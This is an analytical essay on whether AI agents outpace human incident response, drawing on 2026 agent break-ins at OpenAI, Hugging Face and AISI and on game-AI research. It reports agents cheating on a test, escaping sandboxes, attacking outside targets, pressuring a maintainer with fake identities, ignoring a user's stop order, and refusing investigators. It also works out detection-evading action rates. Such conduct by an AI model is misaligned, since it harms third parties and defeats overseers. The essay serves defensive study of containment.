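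or one action every 22 seconds. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Even that is only one every 11 seconds. The desktop agent timed by Aggarwal and colleagues took 8.2 seconds per step, so by itself it could have taken about 47,000 steps in the same period. Three people working eight-hour shifts could have typed a command every 22 seconds around the clock.

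The count leaves out whatever Hugging Face couldn't recover and much of what the agents did inside OpenAI. Still, it is hard to conclude from 2.7 actions a minute that speed alone decided the outcome. Persistence mattered at least as much. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, and a human team whose attempts mostly failed for four days might well have given up. OpenAI had trained the main model in the attack, an internal research model, to be persistent, and it found that its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task.

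The agents also worked in parallel. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, or about one every six seconds. One agent obtained the first Hugging Face credentials from inside the company at 04:38 on 11 July, and the credentials were on the board 26 minutes later. By 16:00 that day, over 90% of the agents that had been on the board for at least a few hours had joined the attack.

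People at OpenAI were much slower to share what they knew than the agents, which were acting on a discovery within half an hour. Responders saw the message board on 27 June, but nine days later, on 6 July, the leaders of the response still hadn't learned of its significance, and the company was making decisions without that information.

Some steps still had to happen in order, even with many agents working in parallel. Hundreds of agents took up the first discovery, but none ran a command on a Hugging Face machine until eleven and a half hours later. The agents also put a lot of effort into communicating. They posted about four messages or files for every action Hugging Face counted, though many of these posts concerned other projects. METR describes agents assigning work, asking each other to hold off, and sometimes getting into conflicts that their rules for cooperation did not settle.

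### Four days on an obstacle that didn't exist

Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes that the agents took less than four hours to find a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, by working out the answer that the scoring program expected. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the answer. They spent the following days trying to get around this check, and METR believes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI and Hugging Face both describe the attack more simply, as an attempt to steal the solutions.

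As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The agents could have submitted their answers on the first evening. In Boyd's terms, they observed and acted quickly but oriented badly, and more messages between agents that shared the mistake didn't correct it. An agent that has misunderstood its situation can do as much damage to a third party as one that hasn't, and in this case the misunderstanding was the reason for the attack on Hugging Face.

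The damage could have been worse if the agents had been trying to cause any. A Hugging Face engineer told Fortune that the agents issued every destructive command to the company's cloud services in a mode that only simulates the result. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. Its 58-hour response was good enough because the agents were trying to cheat on a test, but an intruder trying to delete everything would have had the access to attempt it by Sunday morning.

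### Investigating with AI, after the first models refused

Hugging Face had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, which would have taken one analyst seven working weeks at a minute per event. The company gave the log to AI agents, which reconstructed the sequence of events, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. It says this took hours, while such work usually takes days.

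Hugging Face's engineers first tried leading models hosted by other companies, but these refused to help because the log was full of real attack commands and the models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on its own machines. It doesn't say how much time it lost to the refusals. Few companies are as well equipped to switch models during an emergency. One reader of the disclosure asked what a firm without expensive hardware was supposed to do, and another replied that four small machines would be enough.

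The analysis covered the full log, so at least its final version came after the agents had gone. It is better evidence that AI can speed up reconstructing an attack than containing one. Quick reconstruction still matters, because a company needs to know which credentials to replace before somebody uses them again.

METR's investigators had much the same experience at OpenAI, where safety filters got in their way until OpenAI lifted them. They could then run analysis agents at up to 400 million tokens a minute, about as much text as 1.2 million people could read in a minute. They used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits. They say they could not have done the work in the time they had without this help.

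But the analysis agents were unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a graph, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to side with the agents they were reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that a plainly deceptive act was deceptive. The model doing the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself carried out a small part of the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. The analysis ran to more than a thousand pages, and the investigators spot-checked what they could. AI sped up the reading, but people still had to check the results at their own speed. During a live attack, a team might have to act on such an analysis without checking it at all.

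### Five and a half hours on a Sunday

After Hugging Face cut them off, the agents kept working inside OpenAI. They had regained administrator access to the internal server at 08:46 on 13 July. The alert that finally led to a full response came just over six days later, at 12:03 on 19 July.

OpenAI's responders began shutting down the evaluation at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys (14:43), took control of the machine the server ran on (15:59) and created an administrator account (16:48). At 17:34, an agent solved a challenge it had been assigned.

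Here it mattered whether the response took one hour or five, because a team that had stopped everything within an hour and a half would have prevented most of that list. To do so, it would have had to stop an evaluation spread over a very large number of agents. OpenAI has since said that it is building a tool to halt a given type of evaluation across the whole company, which suggests that its staff had nothing as convenient in July. The full shutdown took even longer. OpenAI had shut down every run it knew of from the research model's family by 23 July, but found one more version still running on 29 July.

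Some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a different internal model and had played no part in the original attack. They regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left on the server. Stopping the agents responsible for an incident therefore doesn't contain it if other agents can use what they left behind.

OpenAI learned of its role in the Hugging Face break-in almost by accident. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already done so. The two companies had been investigating the same attackers, OpenAI as their operator and Hugging Face as their target. By then Hugging Face had published its disclosure, and OpenAI had read it and asked about its own data, but neither company had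 suspected that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

### Was speed the problem?

*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) argues that security engineers should see the incident as a failure of operations more than a breakthrough in AI capability. OpenAI put models trained to find security flaws into separate environments, but let all of them reach a shared component with network access. Browser makers have for decades assumed that an attacker will eventually get out of such an environment, and prepared for it.

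The record up to 8 July mostly supports him. OpenAI had three warnings over six weeks, and neither a slower agent nor a quicker engineer would have changed the advice given on 27 June. His argument is weaker for the days that followed. Hugging Face had built none of OpenAI's test environment, and the attack spread from one of its machines to many overnight. OpenAI instead concludes from the same events that companies should stop assuming an attack needs constant human direction or proceeds one step at a time. That conclusion makes OpenAI's own mistakes look less serious, but the 700 agents are good evidence for it.

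It is also uncertain whether stopping the evaluation on 27 June would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI stopped the agents on 5 July and closed the flaw they had used, but the agents got out again within about a day of restarting. An earlier stop would probably have helped only if someone had used it to ask why agents in separate environments were writing to each other.

### The UK AI Security Institute's three days

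A second case began while OpenAI was still shutting models down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a security exercise 122 times with seven models, which it had deliberately given internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions, in ten of the runs, that went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

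The activity began on Saturday 25 July. On the morning of Tuesday 28 July, AISI's security team received an alert about data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The staff running the evaluation were reading the agent's record within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. Detection took between two and three and a half days, depending on the hour the activity began, and made up about 98% or more of the total response time.

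AISI had no system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran. Its general network monitoring detected the agent only because the agent had used Tor, and an agent that did the same things through an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The agent could not proceed without the maintainer's approval, however fast it wrote, though nobody had told the maintainer that they were acting as a check on an agent. The refusal protected the project during the days when nobody at AISI knew about the attempt. AISI warns that the margin was sometimes narrow. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who check an agent's code often miss its hidden errors, and a busier or more accommodating maintainer might have accepted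 the code.

AISI's quick decision contrasts with OpenAI's on 27 June. Both organisations were running tests that they could stop without cutting off any customers, and both had traced an alert to a particular evaluation. It probably helped that AISI's staff found an attack on an outside project, which nobody could mistake for part of the exercise. OpenAI had also published news of its own incident a week earlier, so it no longer seemed far-fetched that a test agent might attack an outside party.

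A follow-up by the institute, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), replayed the scenario. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Operators who are slow to notice an attack can't count on the agent to restrain itself in the meantime.

AISI's report also refers to recent incidents at Anthropic, which the company found months after they happened. By then, it made little difference whether the response took an hour or a week.

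### Spies with an AI agent

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to do most of the hacking. The agent was doing what the hackers wanted, so this was misuse rather than a loss of control. Anthropic and the victims were the ones who had to respond.

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, at times making several requests per second, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out its extent, closing accounts as it identified them and warning the organisations concerned. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes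 made up credentials, so the spies had to check its work, which used up some of the time they had gained.

Several requests a second is much faster than the 2.7 actions a minute at Hugging Face, yet the investigation still took ten days. Closing each account probably stopped some of the harm early, so the harm was contained gradually rather than continuing unchecked for ten days.

In another case, a single attacker used two AI services against nine Mexican government targets. The campaign lasted about seven weeks, according to a wiki entry, *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*. If that is right, the attacker did not need to act faster than people could respond.

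### A deleted inbox

Only one of these cases closely resembles the race people usually imagine, in which an owner watches an agent do damage and can't stop it in time. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete and to wait for her approval before acting. By her account on X, it began deleting emails anyway and carried on after she ordered it to stop from her phone, so she had to run to the computer it was working on to shut it down.

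The user noticed and understood the problem immediately, and she needed nobody's permission to intervene. All of the delay came from execution, because the stop command she could reach was only a message for the agent to read, and the control that worked was elsewhere. She explained afterwards that her inbox was so large that the agent had condensed its record of their conversation and lost her instruction to wait. The agent had worked well for weeks on a smaller test inbox.

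### Which stage lost the time

| Case | Longest known delay | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 27 June to 5 July | 8 days from alert to shutdown | Decision |
| Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | 46 hours from first command to last recorded action | Detection, because the signal didn't reach a person |
| OpenAI, 8 to 19 July | 11.5 days from internet access to alert | Detection |
| OpenAI, 19 July | 5.5 hours from alert to first runs stopped | Investigation and decision |
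| AISI, 25 to 28 July | 2 to 3.5 days before the alert | Detection |
| Anthropic's own cases | Months before discovery | Detection |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | 10 days of tracing accounts and victims | Investigation |
| Yue's inbox | The run to the computer | Execution |

The table probably understates how long detection takes, because it leaves out incidents that nobody has found. The most damaging delay may still have been the one that followed the decision of 27 June, because the responders made that decision two weeks before the break-in, when they already had most of the facts.

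The Hugging Face figures give a rough idea of how much the agents' speed mattered. The agents needed just under 13 hours to get from one machine to administrator access, and they had 46 hours before their last recorded action, so they could have taken three and a half times as long and still gained that access. If someone had cut them off an hour after their first command, as AISI did an hour after its alert, they would have needed to work about 13 times faster.

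## Speed against planning length when the opponent adapts

The agents that broke into Hugging Face averaged fewer than three actions a minute, but they pursued the same aim for days and passed discoveries to each other on a shared message board. This raises the question of whether an agent that acts very fast but can't plan far ahead is a greater threat than a slow one that can carry out a long plan.

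Whether AI agents can act faster than people can respond depends on loop speed, task horizon and adaptation rate, which are separate quantities. A burglar who can try a thousand keys in a minute has a fast loop. One who spends a month getting a job at the locksmith's has a long task horizon. One who finds a new lock on the door and returns that night with different tools has a high adaptation rate.

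Speed, planning length and the opponent's ability to adapt could each plausibly be the deciding factor. Enough quick attempts can make a plan unnecessary, for example when an agent can try every possible password. But some goals give no sign of progress until the last step, so an agent learns no more from a thousand failed attempts than from one. An opponent who keeps changing its defences can make both quick attempts and planning useless.

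Much of the evidence comes from games, because software records every move and researchers can change one thing at a time. Most of it is several years old, and the programs were built for a single game, unlike today's agents.

### AlphaStar's bursts of speed

In December 2018 AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat two professional StarCraft II players, each by five games to none. StarCraft II is a war game in which both players build bases and command armies at the same time, so acting quickly helps. Dario "TLO" Wünsch was playing a type of army he didn't specialise in, but Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz was among the ten strongest players of the type he used.

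DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) attributed the program's wins over the professional StarCraft II players MaNa and TLO to better decisions rather than faster clicking or reactions. The program averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took an average of 350 milliseconds to respond to what it observed.

These averages were misleading. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) reviewed the recordings and found that in one game MaNa was fastest near the start, when he was switching between groups of units without giving them new orders. AlphaStar was fastest in battle, where its commands mattered most. In every game it won against MaNa, it averaged nearly 500 actions per minute or more over five seconds of combat. Professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 in combat, and Korzekwa found no clear case of anyone exceeding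 450. He concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, although he thought the question was harder to settle than many of DeepMind's critics did. The average for the agents at Hugging Face could hide similar bursts.

DeepMind later limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in five seconds and made it move a camera around the map, as people do. This version still ranked above 99.8% of active players, according to DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (2019). AlphaStar therefore didn't need superhuman bursts of speed to play extremely well, though its ranking doesn't show that the slower version would have beaten MaNa.

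Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested the effect of speed more directly. They trained versions of the program under different limits on its action rate and rated each by the Elo system, in which a player with a lead of d points should score

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a score of 64%.

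| Limit on actions, compared with the normal limit | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Cutting the program's speed limit to a tenth of normal made it play much worse. Halving the limit made almost no difference, and removing the limit made the program play worse. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster versions may have used their training to perfect small manoeuvres instead of learning varied strategies. They ran these tests on one map, with limited training and against other programs, so a fast version might still have an advantage over a person.

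The same study found a larger benefit from training against opponents that looked for weaknesses. Adding programs designed to exploit faults in the main program and its other training partners raised the main program's rating from 1,540 to 1,824. By the formula above, the improved version should score about 84% against the original.

### People against programs that couldn't learn

In January 2019 MaNa played AlphaStar again and won, after finding and exploiting a situation in which the program managed its units badly. He was facing a prototype that had to control a camera and had trained for only seven days, half as long as the versions that had beaten him. Korzekwa thinks these handicaps, more than MaNa's adaptation, were the main reason AlphaStar lost. In DeepMind's tests, versions with as little training lost 94% of their games to the ones that had beaten MaNa.

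Korzekwa found better evidence in recordings of later online games in which players believed they had faced AlphaStar. The program sometimes kept using a strategy that had stopped working, which a skilled human rarely does. DeepMind's ranking couldn't measure this weakness well, because AlphaStar played anonymously and its opponents had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not directly show how well AlphaStar would hold up under repeated play.

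OpenAI offered the public that chance with OpenAI Five, a program that plays the team game Dota 2. After beating the world champions 2–0 in April 2019, it spent four days playing anyone who wanted a game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it won 7,215 of 7,257 games. Its opponents abandoned 3,140 of those, but it also won 99% of the games that people finished. According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, it won 459 games before anyone beat it.

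Of the 3,193 teams that played, 29 won at least once. One team won ten times, and the other 28 had 32 wins between them. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that the team with ten wins consistently used "split-pushing", in which players spread out and attack several places at once. OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles, so split-pushing probably kept it out of the fights it was best at.

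OpenAI had switched off the program's learning during the event, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*. A team that found a weakness could therefore exploit it repeatedly. Very few teams managed to adapt in the four days, even though these conditions strongly favored it. The result is only weak evidence about speed, because the program's average reaction time of 217 milliseconds was close to the typical human time of about 250.

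### A ring of stones

The Go program KataGo plays far better than any person, but it has lost to programs that amateurs can beat. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to defeat KataGo. The attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo running at a strength well above that of the best human players.

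Letting KataGo search longer only partly solved the problem. When it searched ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games to an attacker that searched 600 per move. KataGo evaluated the ring incorrectly, an error of orientation, and a longer search with the same faulty evaluation often reached the same wrong conclusion.

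One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then used the method himself. He won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to win.

Speed did matter in finding the weakness. Many Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had discovered it. Training the attacker took about as much computing as one graphics processor does in six years, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker could practise as often as necessary against a copy of KataGo that never changed. Once the method was known, a person could use it at human speed.

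KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by adding examples of the attack to its training. The original attacker won less and less often, and by May 2023 it could hardly win. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of 400 games with a slightly different version of the attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences.

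- They tested KataGo's own remedy of training on examples of the attack. The original attacker never beat the defended program, but after more training its success rate rose to 92%. That training used only 8% of the computing that had gone into the defence.
- They alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to earlier attackers. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of its computing, won 81% of the time.
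- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one. It still lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker.

The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round defence when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096. Another attacker still won 42% when KataGo searched 65,536, though it had needed much more training. Tseng and colleagues also found that any fixed attack is easy to stop.

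In each of these tests, the side that adapted last had a large advantage. Each defended program stayed fixed while a new attacker trained against it, so the experiments show what happens when the defender's adaptation rate is zero. Tseng and colleagues suggest testing a defence that changes while an attacker trains against it, which would be a fairer test of a company whose engineers respond during an attack.

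### Looking further ahead

The developers of OpenAI Five ran an experiment that changed how far ahead the program planned without making it act faster. A program of this kind learns from rewards, and its training counts later rewards for less. If each step lasts T seconds and a reward counts for γ times as much with each step of delay, Berner and colleagues define the horizon as

H = T / (1 − γ)

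Each step lasted 0.133 seconds. Training continued from a skilled version with a horizon of about three minutes, using longer horizons, the longest between six and twelve minutes. Versions with longer horizons won more often, though each increase helped less than the one before. Looking further ahead therefore helped on its own, at least in a game where plans take minutes to pay off. This horizon measures how distant the rewards are, unlike METR's task horizon, which measures how much human work a task contains.

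METR's RE-Bench, from November 2024, compared language-model agents with human experts on seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. When each side had two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents. With 32 hours in total, divided among several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

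The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as the experts, which helps to explain their early lead. But extra time helped the experts more. A person could use the eighth hour to build on what they had learned in the first seven, while an agent often did best by starting over and keeping its best result. On these problems, fast retries could replace long planning when the time limit was a few hours, but not when it was a few days.

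That ranking is out of date, because METR's 50% horizon for the best public model rose from about an hour in early 2025 to about 12 hours a year later. Those figures come from different tasks than RE-Bench, so they don't show exactly when people would overtake agents today, or whether they still would. But "fast but unable to plan" describes the models of 2024 much better than those of 2026. A group like the one on the message board can also carry out a longer plan than any single member could, if its members leave good notes.

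### What extra thinking time buys in chess

A chess program can use speed to plan further ahead. It tests moves and replies in its own calculations, so it finds bad ideas immediately and without revealing them to the opponent. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) measured how much this helped a program he had trained.

| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain over the row above |
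|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

A tenfold increase from 100 searches to 1,000 should give the program a score of about 94% against its 100-search version. The same tenfold increase from 10,000 to 100,000 should give it only 69% against its 10,000-search version. Some of the drop may come from running more searches in parallel at the higher settings, because each parallel search has to start before the others have finished.

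Hobbyist tests in *time odds matches* on rebel13.nl also found diminishing returns. Increasing the thinking time from one second to sixteen gained 114 rating points for the chess program Stockfish 14 and 180 for Komodo Dragon. A player with sixteen times as long to think would therefore have a clear advantage but be far from certain to win, scoring roughly 66% to 74% against an otherwise equal opponent.

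The historical record looks more favourable to speed. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) examined chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with an average gain of 242 Elo points. Much of that record comes from weaker programs, which had more room to improve. Programmers also improved their methods over that period, so computing power may not account for the whole gain.

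*Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* analysed 12.5 million games and found that players took longer over moves where more thought would help more. In a ten-minute game, they spent about 6.7 seconds longer on a move where extra thought had a large benefit than on one where it had none. A slower side can reduce its disadvantage by allocating time this way, if it can recognise which decisions matter.

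### Speed and stealth

An intruder who wants to remain in a network for months has a reason not to act as fast as possible, because a hundred failed logins in a minute look like an attack, while one a day looks like a forgotten password. OpenAI's agents took over an internal server, and the company eventually discovered this because their heavy use had crashed it.

Security specialists call patient intruders "advanced persistent threats". *Deep Reinforcement Learning for FlipIt Security Game* (2020) describes these threats as stealthy, continuous hacking that can remain undetected for a long time. In Mandiant's figures, spies went undetected for much longer than intruders in general. Patience may help explain the difference, but spies also use better-hidden tools and don't reveal themselves by sending ransom notes.

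Acting slowly has a cost too, because each additional day gives someone another chance to find the intruder by accident. Suppose a job takes N actions, at a rate of r actions per hour. Each action carries a risk of c·r, since it stands out more when the agent works faster, and each hour inside the network carries a background risk of h. The total risk is

R = N × (c·r + h/r)

and the chance of staying unnoticed is e^(−R). The risk is lowest when the agent acts at a rate of √(h/c).

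For example, suppose the job takes 100 actions, h is 0.01 and c is 0.0001. The safest rate is ten actions per hour. At that rate, the agent finishes in ten hours and has an 82% chance of staying unnoticed. If it works ten times faster, that chance falls to 36%. Working ten times slower also lowers it to 36%, because the job then takes more than four days.

An agent that could act every second would therefore do better to act once every six minutes. Alarms that respond to bursts of activity raise c, which lowers the safest rate, while more frequent inspections raise h, which increases it. The two defences work well together because the agent's lowest achievable risk, 2N√(hc), increases with both h and c.

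Software can easily wait by setting a timer, but it is harder for it to resume a plan after a week in which someone has changed the passwords, moved the files and replaced a server. Summer Yue's agent lost an instruction when it condensed the record of a conversation, and an agent that lost an instruction this way halfway through a long break-in could easily give itself away. Stealth therefore requires a long planning horizon even when the agent takes few actions.

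### Twelve changes of the locks

Suppose a company changes the code to a digital vault every six hours. A quick agent trying to work out the code learns one of its twenty parts with each ten-minute attempt, so it needs 200 minutes. If the company changes the code before the agent finishes, the agent has to start again.

If the quick agent starts at a random moment, it has a 44% chance of finishing before the next change. Otherwise it loses its progress and opens the vault 200 minutes after the change. Either way, it takes at most six hours and 40 minutes.

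If each attempt took 20 minutes, the agent would need 400 minutes and would never get in, because the code lasts only 360. The limit is 18 minutes per attempt. A small increase in speed can turn certain failure into certain success when attempts take longer than that, but if they already take much less, more speed only gets the agent in sooner.

A second agent, the planner, spends three days getting its name added to the list of staff who automatically receive each new code. The company changes the code twelve times during those days, but this doesn't affect the plan. But if the planner needed a working code throughout, it would have to replace the code twelve times. With a 95% chance of success each time, it would have a 54% chance of completing the plan. With a 99% chance each time, it would have an 89% chance.

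If the company notices the attempts and starts changing the code every three hours, the quick agent can no longer get in, but the planner isn't affected. If the company instead phones a manager to confirm every new name on the list, it stops the planner but not the quick agent. The company needs to find out which kind of agent it is facing, or adopt both measures.

A regular schedule can still be a reasonable choice, although random resets worked better in the FlipIt game. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) studies a variant of the game that covers key rotation, in which the attacker can easily tell when a key has expired. It proves that a regular schedule is a best response if the attacker's timings are independent random draws from one distribution.

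More speed might also help the planner if its own work fills the three days, since an agent twelve times as fast could finish between two changes of the code. It would gain very little if it spent most of that time waiting for people to answer emails. The agent that needed a maintainer's approval in the UK AI Security Institute's test had this problem.

### When speed can replace planning

The quick agent's attempts build on each other. Many real attacks are more like drawing lots, so suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of earlier failures. Suppose also that each failure has a probability q of getting the agent shut out for good. If there is time for n attempts before the target changes, the chance of success is

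P = p / (p + q − pq) × (1 − [(1 − p)(1 − q)]^n)

Acting faster raises only n, the number of attempts. As n grows, the second factor approaches 1, so P approaches p / (p + q − pq) but can't exceed it, however fast the agent acts. A better plan raises p, which also raises this limit.

Suppose a quick agent makes one attempt per minute and succeeds 5% of the time, while a planner makes one attempt per hour and succeeds 25% of the time. Both have six hours.

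| Chance that a failure gets the agent shut out | Quick agent succeeds | Planner succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 82% |
| 1% | 84% | 81% |
| 5% | 51% | 76% |
| 20% | 21% | 60% |

The quick agent acts sixty times as fast as the planner, but it does better only while the risk per failure is below about 1.3%. A defender who responds to even a small share of failed attempts can therefore cancel a large advantage in speed.

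Slow feedback limits the number of attempts. If an agent acts for one minute and then waits 59 minutes to learn the result, it gets six attempts in six hours. If it acted instantly, it would get 6.1. Running twenty copies in parallel would allow more attempts, but every copy would have to act before any of them knew whether the idea worked, and twenty simultaneous failures would be easy to notice.

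A defender who learns also limits what speed can achieve. Suppose nobody shuts the agent out, but after each failure the defender improves enough to cut the next attempt's chance of success by a fifth. An agent that starts with a 5% chance then has at most about a 22% chance of ever succeeding, however many attempts it makes. If the defender learned nothing, enough attempts would make success almost certain.

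Speed can therefore replace planning when feedback is fast, failed attempts have little consequence and the target doesn't change. These conditions held for the programs that trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. They also hold for an agent that downloads the software a company uses and looks for flaws in it on its own machine. The agent can fail many times there without alerting the company, which sees only the final attack. Frequent changes to a live system give little protection against a flaw in the software itself, unless a change happens to remove the flaw.

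An agent can't rehearse against a company's staff in the same way. It might simulate them with another model, but it would only find out how wrong the simulation was by dealing with the real people. Plans that depend on winning someone's trust, waiting for a delivery or staying unnoticed for months still have to succeed within very few attempts.

### Measuring the three separately

METR's task horizon doesn't measure how agents perform against opponents who adapt, and its 50% figure counts all failures equally. An agent that gives up quietly and one that crashes a server have the same horizon if they fail equally often, but a defender is much more likely to notice the crash. The horizon is also measured in human working time, so a plan that takes two hours of work spread over three weeks counts as a two-hour task, although resuming it after each wait may be the hardest part.

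Each of the game experiments varied only one factor. Vinyals and colleagues changed the action rate, Berner and colleagues changed the horizon, and Tseng and colleagues changed the attacker but kept the defender fixed. To see how the factors interact, researchers would need to vary all three in the same test.

They could give one model the task of reaching a file on an isolated network and run it in eight conditions.

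- **Speed:** the agent acts at its normal speed, or software adds a pause that makes each step take ten times as long.
- **Horizon:** the agent keeps its notes throughout, or software erases them every thirty minutes so that it can't continue a long plan.
- **Adaptation:** the defenders keep the same rules throughout, or they investigate alarms and change their methods.

Erasing the agent's notes is a crude way to shorten its planning horizon, because the agent would also waste time rediscovering what it had noted. But it leaves the model's knowledge and speed unchanged, whereas comparing an old model with a new one would change both along with the horizon. The researchers would record how often the agent reached the file before containment, how many alarms it caused and how long it went unnoticed.

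If slowing the agent tenfold with pauses barely lowered its success rate against adapting defenders, but erasing its notes lowered it a great deal, planning length would be the greater threat in that setting. The opposite result would support the argument from speed. Detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 60% would take about 390 runs at each speed, and the same 780 runs could also test the other two factors. Testing whether speed matters less against defenders who adapt would take about four times as many runs for an effect of the same size.

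People would have to play the adapting defenders in at least some runs, because automated defenders could respond within seconds, which would remove the human delay that a fast agent exploits. Using people would make the experiment slow and expensive.

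## Ways to slow the agent or speed up the response

The company in the storage case could have saved its databases by slowing the agent's deletions or stopping it sooner. It could also have kept copies, and then a few minutes' difference would hardly have mattered. Each approach has drawbacks and fails under certain conditions.

### Limits on rate and spending

A *rate limit* caps how much an agent can do in a given time. When harm adds up steadily, operators can work backwards from the loss they could bear:

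permitted rate = tolerable loss / response time

If the company could tolerate losing ten databases and needed twenty minutes to respond, it should have allowed one deletion every two minutes. That limit would also slow legitimate work, so an approved clean-up of 200 databases would take six hours and forty minutes.

The limit has to count databases, not commands, because one script can delete all 200. It also has to apply to the storage system as a whole, because a hundred copies of an agent, each limited to one deletion every two minutes, could still delete 50 databases a minute.

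A spending cap works the same way. An agent with a budget of $500 a day can't waste more than that, however fast it buys, if the payment system enforces the cap. Knight Capital's account had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it.

Rate limits don't prevent harm from a single act, such as publishing a password, and do very little to stop a slow attack. The recorded actions of the agents that broke into Hugging Face came more slowly than those of a single desktop agent, so a limit strict enough to hold those agents back would have made most agents useless. The argument for rate limits also relies more on arithmetic and the experience of trading firms than on trials with AI agents.

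### A pause before the irreversible

A company can instead require a pause only before actions that nobody can reverse. When the agent asks to delete the databases, the storage system alerts the engineer, waits thirty minutes, and then deletes them unless somebody cancels the request. The engineer in the storage case needed twenty minutes, so every database would have survived. The agent can do other work while it waits, so the pause delays a few actions but hardly lowers throughput.

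But the pause has to be longer than the response. A half-hour pause would have run out eleven times during OpenAI's response on 19 July. When nobody may be watching, it is safer to make the action wait for a person's approval. Somebody also has to decide in advance which actions are irreversible, which is easy for deleting a database but hard for sending an email.

### Approval by a person

In theory, requiring approval for every action limits an agent more than any of these measures. Suppose an agent needs 8.2 seconds per step, like the desktop agent that Aggarwal and colleagues timed, and then waits 30 seconds for a person to approve the next one. It completes 94 steps an hour instead of 439. Doubling the agent's speed would raise that to only 106, and even an infinitely fast agent could not exceed 120, because the person takes 30 seconds to approve each step.

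This protects the company only if the person reads the requests. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a person who spends 30 seconds on each will read for more than eight hours, on average, for every dangerous one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove users are careless, but an experiment Anthropic commissioned provides stronger evidence that they are.

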